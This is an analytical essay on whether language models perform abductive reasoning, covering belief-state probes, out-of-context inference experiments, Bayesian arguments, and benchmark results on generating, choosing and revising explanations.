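Two different beliefs can give the same forecast for the next token. After seeing either 01 or 10, an observer who has just started watching gives 0 and 1 equal chances. But after 01 the next digit must be the random one, so the digit after that is certain to be 0, while after 10 it isn't certain. An observer who kept only the forecast for the next token couldn't distinguish the two cases. A transformer can look back at the whole text, so the theory doesn't strictly require it to keep track of beliefs, but Shai and colleagues predicted that it would.

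Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. An ideal observer's possible beliefs about the current hidden state, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. When the researchers used linear regression to look for these beliefs in the network's 64 activations, the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the inputs and applied it to the remaining 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

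Shai and colleagues used a second process because the first could not show whether the network stored more than its next forecast. The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal observer can be in 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between these beliefs matched distances in the network's activations with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-token forecasts, R² was 0.31. The network therefore distinguished between beliefs even when they gave the same next-token forecast, though this pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all its layers.

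This is good evidence against the idea that training a network to predict the next token can teach it only which tokens tend to follow which. But these processes had three to five hidden states and at most three distinct tokens. For natural language, the beliefs would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so a model could hold them only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and finding information in activations doesn't show that the network's output depends on it. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear form. As of April 2026, researchers had only a limited understanding of how a language model's circuits generate and select hypotheses, according to Salimi and colleagues.

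### A fact that no document states

The networks in those experiments inferred the state of a process from the text in front of them. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact during training from evidence scattered across thousands of documents. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements such as one giving the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, and other code numbers stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city in the statements was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. The training data included about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, which gave its distance and direction from other places but no name or other information about it.

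Treutlein and colleagues then asked the models which city "City 50337" was, without including distances in the prompt or letting them write out any reasoning. Ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They also gave a 57 per cent probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The training loss rewarded only accurate distances and directions, yet the models acquired a hypothesis that explained them and could use it to answer quite different questions.

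They ran four other tasks:

- **Coins.** The model saw individual tosses and had to judge a coin's bias. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models' absolute accuracy was low, but from the probabilities they gave to 0.8, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.
- **Functions.** The model saw single pairs of inputs and outputs. It could often write a definition of a simple function such as x + 14, and it could run functions backwards. It also learned less familiar ones such as x + 883, but struggled with more complex formulas.
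- **Mixtures of functions.** Each document used one of two functions, and nothing indicated that there were two. GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly.
- **Parity.** The model had to work out the values of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, from whether sums of them were odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent.

The researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. When they put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, it essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks. The fine-tuned models therefore probably didn't solve the problems by recalling their training examples and working out the answer when asked.

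The results are impressive, but they fall far short of ideal inference. Three accurate distances are normally enough to locate a point on the globe, and thousands of noisy ones should be enough to identify a famous city. The fine-tuned models predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres, so they had roughly located cities that they often failed to name. Each training set also covered a single narrow task, while real pretraining data would scatter the clues among irrelevant documents. Finally, the models already had a concept of Paris, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to it, which is easier than forming the concept.

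### Thagard's tests of ChatGPT

The philosopher Paul Thagard judged in 2021 that AI would probably need centuries to fill the gaps in its abilities. "I have never been so wrong so fast," he writes in *AI Boom or Doom?* (Thagard, 2026). In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, Thagard (2024) proposes benchmarks for creating and evaluating explanatory hypotheses. He tested ChatGPT with ordinary questions instead of artificial data and reports that it did both in many domains, though only with words and images.

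In the book, Thagard also takes up examples that critics had chosen. When he asked about Chomsky's apple, ChatGPT answered that it would fall because of gravity, that it would not have fallen if the hand had stayed closed, and that without gravity it would not fall even from an open hand. His next example came from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's research on how children learn about causes. In one experiment, children work out which objects are "blickets" by seeing which ones set off a machine, and they ignore shape and colour. Gopnik and colleagues had reported that LaMDA, an older Google model, failed at this. Thagard renamed the objects "goobles" so that ChatGPT couldn't just look up the answer, and it picked the right one.

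These answers refute Chomsky's claim that such systems don't posit causal mechanisms, if that is a claim about what they write. They are much weaker evidence about how the systems work. Physics textbooks often discuss falling objects, and renaming a well-known experiment does little to disguise it. Single conversations also give no error rate. When Thagard asked ChatGPT how it had identified the gooble, it described hypotheses about what might set off the machine and said it had not used Bayesian probabilities because it didn't have them. But a model's description of its reasoning is also generated text, and may not show how it reached its answer. If Xie and colleagues are right, ChatGPT could have weighed the hypotheses in its activations without being able to report it.

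Thagard's account of why the answers are good is close to the argument from prediction. He quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said". Thagard suspects that training makes a model's picture of a subject coherent, so that many documents naming Ottawa as Canada's capital override a stray one naming Toronto, though a simple majority vote would also give Ottawa. He thinks it would be worth trying to show that training produces the constraints used to calculate explanatory coherence (how well a set of hypotheses and evidence fits together), but so far this is a conjecture.

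### Does weighing hypotheses amount to accepting one?

Inference to the best explanation ends when someone accepts a hypothesis, but the ideal predictor never accepts one. After three heads, it still gives the fair coin a 15 per cent chance, so it forecasts heads with probability 0.84, which neither hypothesis would give on its own. This is right for prediction, because treating the coin as certainly biased would give a forecast of 0.9, which is too high. A language model can still pick one hypothesis when someone asks which coin it was. But if it samples its answer in proportion to the posterior, it will say "fair" in 15 per cent of conversations. Whether it always chooses the more probable hypothesis depends on how people post-train and use it.

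Text adds a complication because the immediate cause of a sentence about a wet lawn is a writer, not the rain. Shai and colleagues point out that a model must infer which user it is dealing with as well as what is going on in the text. If a writer blames the sprinkler for every wet lawn, the best continuation will mention the sprinkler even when the rest of the page makes it obvious that it rained. The model may still need to infer the rain to predict other sentences, such as one about a ruined picnic. It would then write that the sprinkler wet the lawn despite having inferred that the rain did.

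Predictive accuracy also cannot distinguish between hypotheses that make exactly the same predictions. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of tokens, and they expect a network to represent the smallest one. Douven points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's version of the ether theory make the same predictions, but most people regard special relativity as the better explanation, mainly because it does without the ether. Favoring special relativity would not lower a model's loss on any measurement, though the model could learn to favor it from physicists' writing.

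### Where the prior comes from

The ideal predictor takes its prior from the training data. If only one record in a hundred came from the biased coin, three heads would raise the probability of that coin from 1 to about 6 per cent, and the predicted chance of another head would be 0.52 instead of 0.84. This does no harm if the training data resembles the situation in which someone uses the model. But people write far more about plane crashes than about safe landings, so how often a cause appears in text can differ greatly from how often it occurs in the world.

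The problem is worse if the true hypothesis has a prior of zero. Suppose someone tosses a coin with heads on both sides, and a predictor's only hypotheses are a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The predictor will come to assign almost all its probability to the second hypothesis, but even after a thousand heads it will never give the next head a probability above 0.9. Bayes' theorem only redistributes probability among existing hypotheses. So the argument from prediction better supports the claim that models can select hypotheses than the claim that they can generate them, unless training also teaches a model to build new hypotheses from familiar parts. The models that learned x + 883 may have done this in a small way.

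### Is Bayesian updating abduction?

Bayes' theorem has no term for explanation, so a critic could accept everything so far and still deny that the ideal predictor performs abduction. A probabilistic rule of abduction might raise the probability of whichever hypothesis best explains the data. For example, it could add 0.1 to the biased coin's 0.85 and rescale the total to 1, which gives about 0.87. Van Fraassen objected in 1989 that any such rule is redundant if it agrees with Bayes' theorem and exploitable if it disagrees, because a bookmaker can offer its user a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

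Douven isn't persuaded, because a rule that loses money to a bookmaker may have compensating advantages. He cites work suggesting that some versions of abduction give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' theorem does. Experiments by Douven and Jonah Schupbach found that explanatory considerations pull people's judgments away from strictly Bayesian ones. In a later analysis, participants who gave these considerations more weight tended to be more accurate.

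This dispute matters for language models because pretraining favours forecasts that follow Bayes' theorem. Heads follows three heads 84 per cent of the time, so any bonus that moves the forecast away from 0.84 increases the average loss. A perfectly trained base model would therefore apply no bonus. If Douven is right that good explanatory reasoning sometimes departs from Bayes' theorem, such a model would lack part of what makes that reasoning abduction. Post-training might restore it, since a reward for correct final answers could favour models that settle on the true hypothesis quickly.

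Lipton thought inference to the best explanation and Bayesian reasoning fit together. Bayes' theorem shows how to revise probabilities but not what they should be at the start, and he proposed that explanatory considerations should set the priors and, where necessary, the likelihoods (how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence). Douven replies that this advice is hard to apply. By ordinary Bayesian standards any consistent set of priors is acceptable, so someone who already favours the best explanations for no reason has nothing to change. Other philosophers, including Samir Okasha and Timothy McGrew, treat explanatory considerations as a rough guide for people who can't work out the probabilities.

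On this last view, which resembles Dellsén's, a system that weighed hypotheses correctly would achieve the purpose of abduction. Lipton's view requires more, since something like simplicity or unity would also have to shape the model's priors. That could happen if simple explanations are true more often in the situations people write about, or if training favours simple solutions, but the argument from prediction doesn't show that either is the case.

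### How near the optimum a model must be

The argument so far describes a model at the lowest possible loss. Whether gradient descent gets a large network near that point is a separate question, and so is whether a model that predicts planetary orbits accurately has found the law behind them. But even a model very close to the lowest possible loss may not have weighed the hypotheses. For example, a simple rule for the coin records is to add one to the number of heads and divide by the number of tosses plus two. After three heads in a row, it forecasts a 0.80 chance of another. The rule ignores the fact that there are two kinds of coin, but its average loss on the next toss is 0.443, compared with 0.437 for the ideal predictor. The difference becomes obvious only on unusual records. After 20 heads in a row, the rule forecasts a 0.95 chance of heads, while the ideal predictor stays just below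 0.9.

In Xie and colleagues' experiments with a 50-token vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer had a slightly lower loss on held-out text than an LSTM (1.33 against 1.35), but the LSTM was 11 percentage points more accurate when it had to infer the concept behind a prompt.

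## How well models generate, choose and revise explanations in tests

Researchers also test abduction directly, because a low loss does not guarantee good inference. They give a model some observations and score the hypothesis it chooses or writes. Models now do about as well as people at choosing between two short explanations of everyday events. They score much lower when they write the explanation themselves. In the few tests that supply evidence in stages, models seldom abandon a wrong first guess.

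### The two-choice story test

In 2020, Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues published a test that researchers still use. They took the beginnings and endings of short stories and asked people to write what might have happened in between. Other people then changed each explanation as little as possible to make it wrong, and a filter kept the pairs that an early language model was worst at telling apart. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The right explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

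The best model of 2020 chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for people. In their survey of April 2026, Salimi and colleagues measured 87.2 per cent for both GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4. In November, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) reported 94 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. That result came from only 50 items, so one answer changes the score by two percentage points and the model's small lead over people means little.

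The human score also depends on how researchers test people. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 of the items to 120 people and eight models with downloadable parameters. The models scored between 82.5 and 89.4 per cent, and the people scored 78.8. Arthur had told the people to answer as quickly as they could while staying accurate, which may explain why they scored lower than the people in 2020.

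The items have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. Arthur can't rule this out but thinks memorisation is not the whole story, because the models and the people tended to fail on the same items. A model that had memorised the answers should get nearly all of them right. But the shared errors could also arise because some items have no clear right answer. On items that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, people were right 48.7 per cent of the time, which is about chance. If those items are unclear, a perfect score would require a model to guess what the test's creators had in mind, and the last few percentage points would be weak evidence of its skill at abduction.

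### Choosing an explanation and writing one

AbductionBench combines 27 existing datasets from ten fields, including medicine, detective puzzles, formal logic and cybersecurity. In 21 datasets the model gets all the evidence at once, in five it has to request evidence, and in one the evidence arrives in a fixed sequence. The researchers ran eight language models on 50 items from each dataset. The four larger models were GPT-5.6-Luna from OpenAI, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Gemma-4-31B from Google, and Qwen-3.5-27B from Alibaba. The other four were much smaller Gemma and Qwen models. The researchers did not test the strongest public models, so the scores don't measure the best that AI could do in late 2026.

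Two of the datasets have both a choosing and a writing version. On the story test, the average score was 84.5 per cent for choosing an explanation and 38.2 per cent for writing one. On e-CARE, a collection of everyday causes and effects, the averages were 82.8 and 47.5. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. With two options, a model that knows the answer to 69 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest would score about 84.5, and 69 is still far above the 38.2 for writing.

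The way answers were marked explains some of the rest. A written explanation counted as correct only if another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged that it matched the dataset's reference answer. Saying that Alec had tripped over a prop would explain the ending well, but it would not match the reference answer, which was a ringing phone. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues instead had a judge compare each model's explanation with the one a person had written. The judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanation in 71.3 per cent of the stories. A model can therefore write explanations that a judge prefers to the reference answer and still score badly when only matches to that answer count.

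The survey's medical test gives a fairer comparison, because a diagnosis has a name and there is less room for equally good alternatives. When GPT-5.4 ranked diagnoses from a list, the right one was among its top three in 98.7 per cent of cases. When it had to name three diagnoses itself, the right one was among them in 63 per cent. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5 3B, scored 70 per cent when ranking and 32 per cent when naming. GPT-5.4's own list therefore omitted the right diagnosis in more than a third of cases, which is an example of van Fraassen's bad lot. A test that supplies the candidates would not detect this problem.

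### Marking an open answer

Language models now mark much of the work in this field, because reading tens of thousands of explanations by hand would be too expensive. AbductionBench checked random samples of verdicts from its judge model and improved the judge's instructions, but did not systematically measure how often the judge was right. A judge with the same blind spots as the model it marks could accept a bad explanation or reject an unusual but good one.

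Older automatic measures are no better. They score an explanation by how closely its words or meaning resemble those of the reference answer. In the survey by Salimi and colleagues, eleven models explained unlikely outcomes from a dataset called UNcommonsense. On one such measure, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first and GPT-5.4 second from last. But GPT-5.4 was one of the best explainers according to the judge, which chose its explanations over those of crowd workers 84 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for DeepSeek's.

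IBE-Eval, which Dhairya Dalal and colleagues published in 2024, scores explanations by something closer to Harman's criteria. It starts from a question with two or more possible causes and an explanation for each. It then scores every explanation on four features:

- **Consistency:** whether the explanation logically leads to the observed outcome.
- **Parsimony:** how few steps and extra assumptions it needs.
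- **Coherence:** how well each step follows from the others.
- **Uncertainty:** how much the wording hedges.

For a wet lawn and a wet street, rain would score better on parsimony than a sprinkler plus a road-sweeper, and adding "perhaps" to either explanation would worsen its uncertainty score. The scoring doesn't require a reference answer. Arthur cites this work as evidence that explicit criteria improve the evaluation of commonsense explanations. Uncertainty is the weakest of the four criteria because it measures wording, not whether the confidence is justified. A model would score better on it by stating a false explanation firmly than by admitting real doubt.

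Even a perfect judge would need to know what counts as plausible, and people disagree about that. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues object in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* that earlier methods assume everyone holds the same commonsense beliefs. For example, someone who lives in a desert and sees wet grass should suspect the sprinkler before the rain.

### Producing several hypotheses

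Researchers can avoid relying on a single reference answer by asking a model for many hypotheses and checking each against the observations. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *GEAR*, using hypotheses that a computer can run. In one of their examples, a hidden rule turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. The rule might be "always answer 1", "reverse the digits" or "divide the number by itself". All three fit, but reversing the digits of 20 gives 2, while the other two rules give 1.

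GEAR scores a set of hypotheses in three ways. A hypothesis is consistent if it fits every observation. It is more general if it makes predictions for more inputs that the model has not seen, so a table listing only the three known pairs scores badly. The set is diverse if its members make different predictions. "Always answer 1" and "reverse the digits" count as different explanations because they give 1 and 2 for the input 20, whereas two rewordings of the same rule would add no diversity.

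Nine models from 2024 and 2025 produced 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 problems. Only 17,835 of them, or 35 per cent, were consistent with the observations, and most of the others contradicted at least one. The rate is low partly because each model kept proposing hypotheses for a problem until it had failed three times. A model that began with three good answers and then ran out of ideas would have a success rate of only 50 per cent. The rate is more useful for comparing models. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini produced the most consistent hypotheses, while only around 20 per cent of those from open models with about 70 billion parameters were consistent.

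He and colleagues also estimate that marking against a single reference answer would reject about 80 per cent of equally plausible hypotheses, counting a hypothesis as plausible if it fits the observations shown. Harman would not have accepted that definition, since "always answer 1" is simpler than "reverse the digits" and so arguably a better explanation of the same three facts. He and colleagues reply that inference to the best explanation leaves "best" undefined, and they prefer Peirce's broader idea of abduction as producing hypotheses worth testing. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a good estimate of how often this marking method rejects hypotheses that fit the data, but it overstates how often the method rejects good explanations, unless fit is all that matters.

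They then trained three small models to prefer hypotheses with higher scores. The training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on new problems, with three attempts at each, from 0.4 to 6.5 per cent. But it also raised the share of answers in the required format from 15 to 97 per cent, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to write answers that the computer could run. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which describes another method of training models for abduction, warns that existing benchmarks often make it hard to separate better abduction from familiarity with a particular subject, answer format or way of checking answers.

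*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find every hypothesis that fits the observations, using problems small enough for a program to list all the answers. In one problem, the model is shown from above which squares of a grid have blocks on them and must propose the height of each stack. If three squares have stacks, each one to three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements fit the view. The model gets as many attempts as there are fitting arrangements. The test measures validity (the share of proposals that fit), uniqueness (the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal) and recovery (the share of all fitting arrangements that the model finds).

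When there were 27 arrangements to find, GPT-5 found 98.8 per cent of them. When there were 125, GPT-5 found 75.2 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.8 per cent and Grok 4 79.2 per cent, although all their proposals were valid. In a similar task with 160 possible diagrams of causes and effects, the three models again made only valid proposals but found between 58 and 72 per cent of the diagrams. Chen and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that a model keeps giving the same few answers.

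Their own formula suggests a milder description. If a sampler chose at random among 125 valid arrangements, with equal chances for each and no memory of earlier choices, it would find about 63 per cent of them in 125 attempts:

1 − (1 − 1/125)¹²⁵ ≈ 0.63

The models did about that well, so these scores alone don't show a strong preference for particular answers. But avoiding all repeats would have given them a perfect score, which means they made poor use of the earlier proposals in their prompts.

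A third task provides better evidence that models favour simple hypotheses. The hypotheses in this task are logical formulas that relate a child's traits to those of its parents. Under the usual procedure, none of seven models found a valid formula with more than three logical operators, though GPT-5 found 61 per cent of the simpler ones. Tripling the number of attempts did not reliably help. When the researchers asked for formulas of a given complexity, Grok 4 found 17 per cent of the complex ones and GPT-5 found 3 per cent. Favouring simple hypotheses is sensible when choosing which one to believe, but doing so when listing the candidates can leave out the true hypothesis if it is complex.

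### Choosing in harder cases

Choosing is also hard when the evidence is long or the candidate explanations differ only subtly. True Detective is a collection of mystery stories in which the reader has to name the culprit. In April 2026, Salimi and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's accuracy at 42.9 per cent. People average 47 per cent, and the best human solvers exceed 80. By November, the top score in AbductionBench was 73.3 per cent. The two studies used different prompts and samples, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

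AbductionBench also included Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice with probabilities and writes no text. It got 86.7 per cent on the story test, slightly above the average for the language models, but only 36 per cent on True Detective. A system can evidently score well on the story test without writing out its reasoning. Solving the True Detective mysteries takes something more, probably the ability to combine many clues scattered across a long text.

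*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared abduction with deduction by rearranging the same sentences. From "All things that were in the bag are white" and "These balls are white", the abductive answer is that the balls were in the bag. In half of the 216 problems, the right answer was that neither option was a good explanation. In one of these, the rule is that everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy, and the observation is that these cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but their spiciness does not explain where they were made.

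Without worked examples, GPT-4 answered 41.67 per cent of the abductive problems and 72.22 per cent of the deductive ones correctly. It got 83 per cent of the abductive problems right when one of the two options was a good explanation, but none of the 108 problems where neither option was good. This looks like the tendency to explain too readily that Floridi and colleagues describe. However, the instructions asked for the most plausible hypothesis, so a model could reasonably pick a statement that was certain to be true. The models were also limited to ten tokens per answer, so they could not reason in writing. With eight worked examples, Llama-3-70B improved from 37 to 75 per cent on abduction, while GPT-4 fell to 29 per cent. The study appeared in March 2026 but tested only GPT-3.5, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Llama 3, so it is weak evidence about current models.

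Evidence that abduction in general is harder than deduction is no stronger. A survey by Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three earlier studies and found median accuracies of 80 per cent for deduction, 42.5 per cent for abduction and 28.8 per cent for induction. The datasets differed, so these medians may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than the kind of reasoning. *Graph of States*, a paper on a new method for abductive tasks, claims that language models have already mastered both deduction and induction, which fits poorly with the low median for induction.

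*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) separates noticing that something needs an explanation from finding the explanation. Its test, Elenchos, secretly changes the rules of a formal system. In a simplified example, a normal calculator multiplies before it adds, so it gives 14 for 2 + 3 × 4. If another calculator gives 20, its rules have clearly changed, but it might add before it multiplies or it might work from left to right. Entering 2 × 3 + 4 would show which, because the first rule gives 14 and the second gives 10.

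Elenchos tests models on systems such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for defining and applying functions. A model compares the original system with one that may have been altered, and has to say whether and how the rules have changed. Steiglechner and colleagues found that frontier and mid-tier models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify the change. They did substantially worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. The models had to work out which changes from a fixed set accounted for all the differences, so they did not need to invent a new kind of hypothesis, but they also could not find the answer by relying on a familiar explanation.

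### Revising a first guess

New evidence can overturn an abductive conclusion, but most tests supply all the evidence at once. One dataset in AbductionBench supplies it in stages. The model has to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Over four to six turns, it receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about the group's motives, techniques and past operations, and it names a suspect after each turn.

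In 78.5 per cent of 400 episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. The published scores imply that its first answer was wrong in about 326 of the episodes, and only seven of those ended with the right answer. In two others, the model switched from the right group to a wrong one. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer more often, in 48 per cent of its episodes, but never found the right group.

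The researchers conclude that models anchor on their first explanation and fail to update it. That may be true, but a model also can't correct its answer if it has never learned what distinguishes one hacking group from another. The later evidence might also be less informative than the first few items. Giving the same models all the evidence at once would help to separate these possibilities. If they then named the right group much more often, the order of the evidence would explain the earlier errors.

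In all the tasks with several turns, the researchers also asked for direct answers and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which doesn't let users switch it off. People who had to name a culprit after every clue, with no time to think, might also stick to their first answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models revise hypotheses when they can reason at length.

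The board game Concept, in which players guess a word from clues that arrive one after another, provides separate evidence of the same weakness. Gevers and Daelemans, in *Do You Get the Hint?*, report that people succeed more than 90 per cent of the time and that none of the models they tested exceeded 40 per cent. The models had trouble correcting their first hypotheses as new clues came in and working out what the other players meant by a clue. The second difficulty is about understanding people, so the gap in scores does not measure revision alone. *Graph of States* also lists failed backtracking among the common faults of language models on abductive tasks, along with made-up evidence and stopping too early.

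In the five interactive datasets of AbductionBench, the model decides what to ask. In four of them it diagnoses simulated or recorded patients, and in the fifth it looks for the cause of a failure in a cloud computing system. No model found the cause of the cloud failure in more than 10 per cent of cases, and four of the eight models never did. Across all five datasets, a judge considered only 35 per cent of the opening questions relevant to the right answer. Episodes that began with a relevant question ended correctly 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for the rest.

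A model that already suspects the right disease will both ask about it and diagnose it, so a good opening question doesn't necessarily cause the correct diagnosis. Questions became less relevant as an episode went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant questions fell from 52 to 25 per cent. But easy cases end early, so later questions come mostly from difficult ones, and the researchers acknowledge that this explains part of the decline.

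### Does longer reasoning make explanations worse?

When Salimi and colleagues asked models for a chain of thought in AbductionBench, the models were less accurate when they wrote longer chains. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5 per cent of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1 per cent when it wrote eight. On inputs of more than 2,000 tokens, it scored 85.8 per cent with three or four steps and 33.3 per cent with eight. Two of the three models they examined in detail were less accurate with long chains than they were on average when answering directly.

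This could happen even if reasoning always helped. Suppose that half of the cases are easy and half are hard. A model gets 80 per cent of the easy cases right when it answers directly and 90 per cent when it writes three steps. It gets 30 per cent of the hard cases right when it answers directly and 50 per cent when it writes nine steps. The nine-step chains are then right less often than the three-step chains, and less often than direct answers, which average 55 per cent across all cases, even though reasoning improved the results on both kinds of case.

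Arthur found that all eight models wrote more about harder stories, measured by how long people took to answer, even after allowing for the length of the text. Arthur also varied the amount of reasoning on the same stories, which is a much better test of its effect. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high increased the share of stories it got right from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent, and from 53.8 to 69.2 per cent on the third that people found hardest. Steiglechner and colleagues saw only modest gains from more reasoning on Elenchos, but they describe this finding as preliminary.

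AbductionBench also compares direct answers with written reasoning on the same items. Asking for a chain of thought helped most when the explanation had to follow from several premises. On one set of logic problems, it raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13.3 to 68 per cent. But it often lowered scores when models had to propose a hypothesis. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent when proposing mechanisms in materials science. Some of the smaller Qwen models often failed to complete their chains of thought, and the researchers scored only the completed answers, so those models' figures are less reliable.

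A chain of thought is also an uncertain guide to how a model reached its answer. In a True Detective story about a murder in a department store fitting room, GPT-5.6-Luna worked through the timeline and called Justin Tanner "a likely suspect". It then answered Ed Puckett, but the murderer was Tanner. In another mystery, Gemini-3.8-Flash ended its reasoning by re-examining the case against one suspect, Homer, then correctly named the other, Clara.

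## Whether models find explanations that were not in their training data

Every benchmark question has an answer that somebody already knew, so a good score doesn't show that a model can find an explanation nobody has written down. In *Mean Articulation Machines* (Strategy Science, 2026), McBride argues that language models with their current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". People describe a breakthrough in text after they make it, but in McBride's view nobody can extract the next one from existing text.

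Several results from the second half of 2026 are relevant to this claim. How strongly they count against it depends on what the system observed, what it inferred, who or what checked the inference, and how much people guided the search.

### The argument from frequency

McBride argues that during pretraining a model learns frequent patterns quickly and gives them a high probability, so its answers tend towards the "center of gravity" of what people have said on a subject. The software that picks each token often discards the least likely ones before choosing, which suppresses rare combinations further. The hardest task for such a system is therefore to produce a true idea that contradicts several accepted beliefs at once.

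One of McBride's examples is special relativity, which rejected both absolute time and the ether. A model trained on the physics of 1905 would have kept both, because nearly everyone did. Another is the first iPhone, which had no keyboard, a sealed battery and a glass screen when the industry thought each of these was a mistake. McBride argues that telling a model to reject an accepted theory would not solve the problem, because the user would not know which theory to reject, or how.

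This argument moves too quickly from the frequency of words to the frequency of ideas. The product of two particular twelve-digit numbers has probably never appeared in print, yet a model that writes out the long multiplication can reach it by steps that are each highly probable. Discarding unlikely tokens doesn't remove unlikely arguments. If an argument is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the model will write that exact argument only about three times in 100,000 attempts, even though every token in it was the most likely choice.

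The point about not knowing which belief to reject is stronger, but it assumes that someone has to know this beforehand. A search can try rejecting many beliefs in turn if there is a way to check whether it has succeeded. *Mean Articulation Machines* also acknowledges that no benchmark measures whether models can produce true ideas that contradict a consensus, so its conclusion about the hardest tasks depends mainly on the argument about architecture.

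### Diagnosing unusual patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO in Science. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test, which turns 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. The system chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and it can stop at any point and name a disease. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals findings on request. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of clinical experts. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the lead researchers told Reuters that the system updates its working hypotheses throughout. The models in AbductionBench, by contrast, mostly kept their first suspect.

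The system was right in 83 per cent of these cases, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. Physicians without reference materials were right in 22 per cent of the hard cases, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

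The comparison favors the system because the physicians were generalists. 박 relays the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital. The journal also publishes its cases with their solutions, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. The patients were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether real patients would fare better.

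The result still counts against one version of McBride's claim, because the hard cases are highly unusual and a system that named the most common cause of each symptom would get most of them wrong. But every disease on the system's list was already in the medical literature. The system had to find which known disease explained a new set of findings, and its answer was checked against the journal's own diagnosis. Physicians helped design the procedure, and the system chose the questions in each case.

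### Finding the key to a cipher

A cipher key is a hypothesis in almost exactly Peirce's sense. Someone observes a page of meaningless symbols, and if a certain key were correct, the symbols would turn into sensible sentences as a matter of course. When the codebook is lost and nobody has read the message, neither the key nor the decoded text can be in a model's training data.

In 1809 Napoleon had his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, send a coded letter to General Marmont. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of the letter, and had a solution six hours later. The letter contains about 1,300 units of cipher and 155 different symbols, and researchers had previously identified 33 of the symbols. According to a Chinese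 report, IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026), the model read the symbols from the scan, tried large numbers of assignments of letters and words to symbols, and scored the results against patterns in historical French, including novels by Dumas and Hugo. It also worked out that some symbols stood for whole words.

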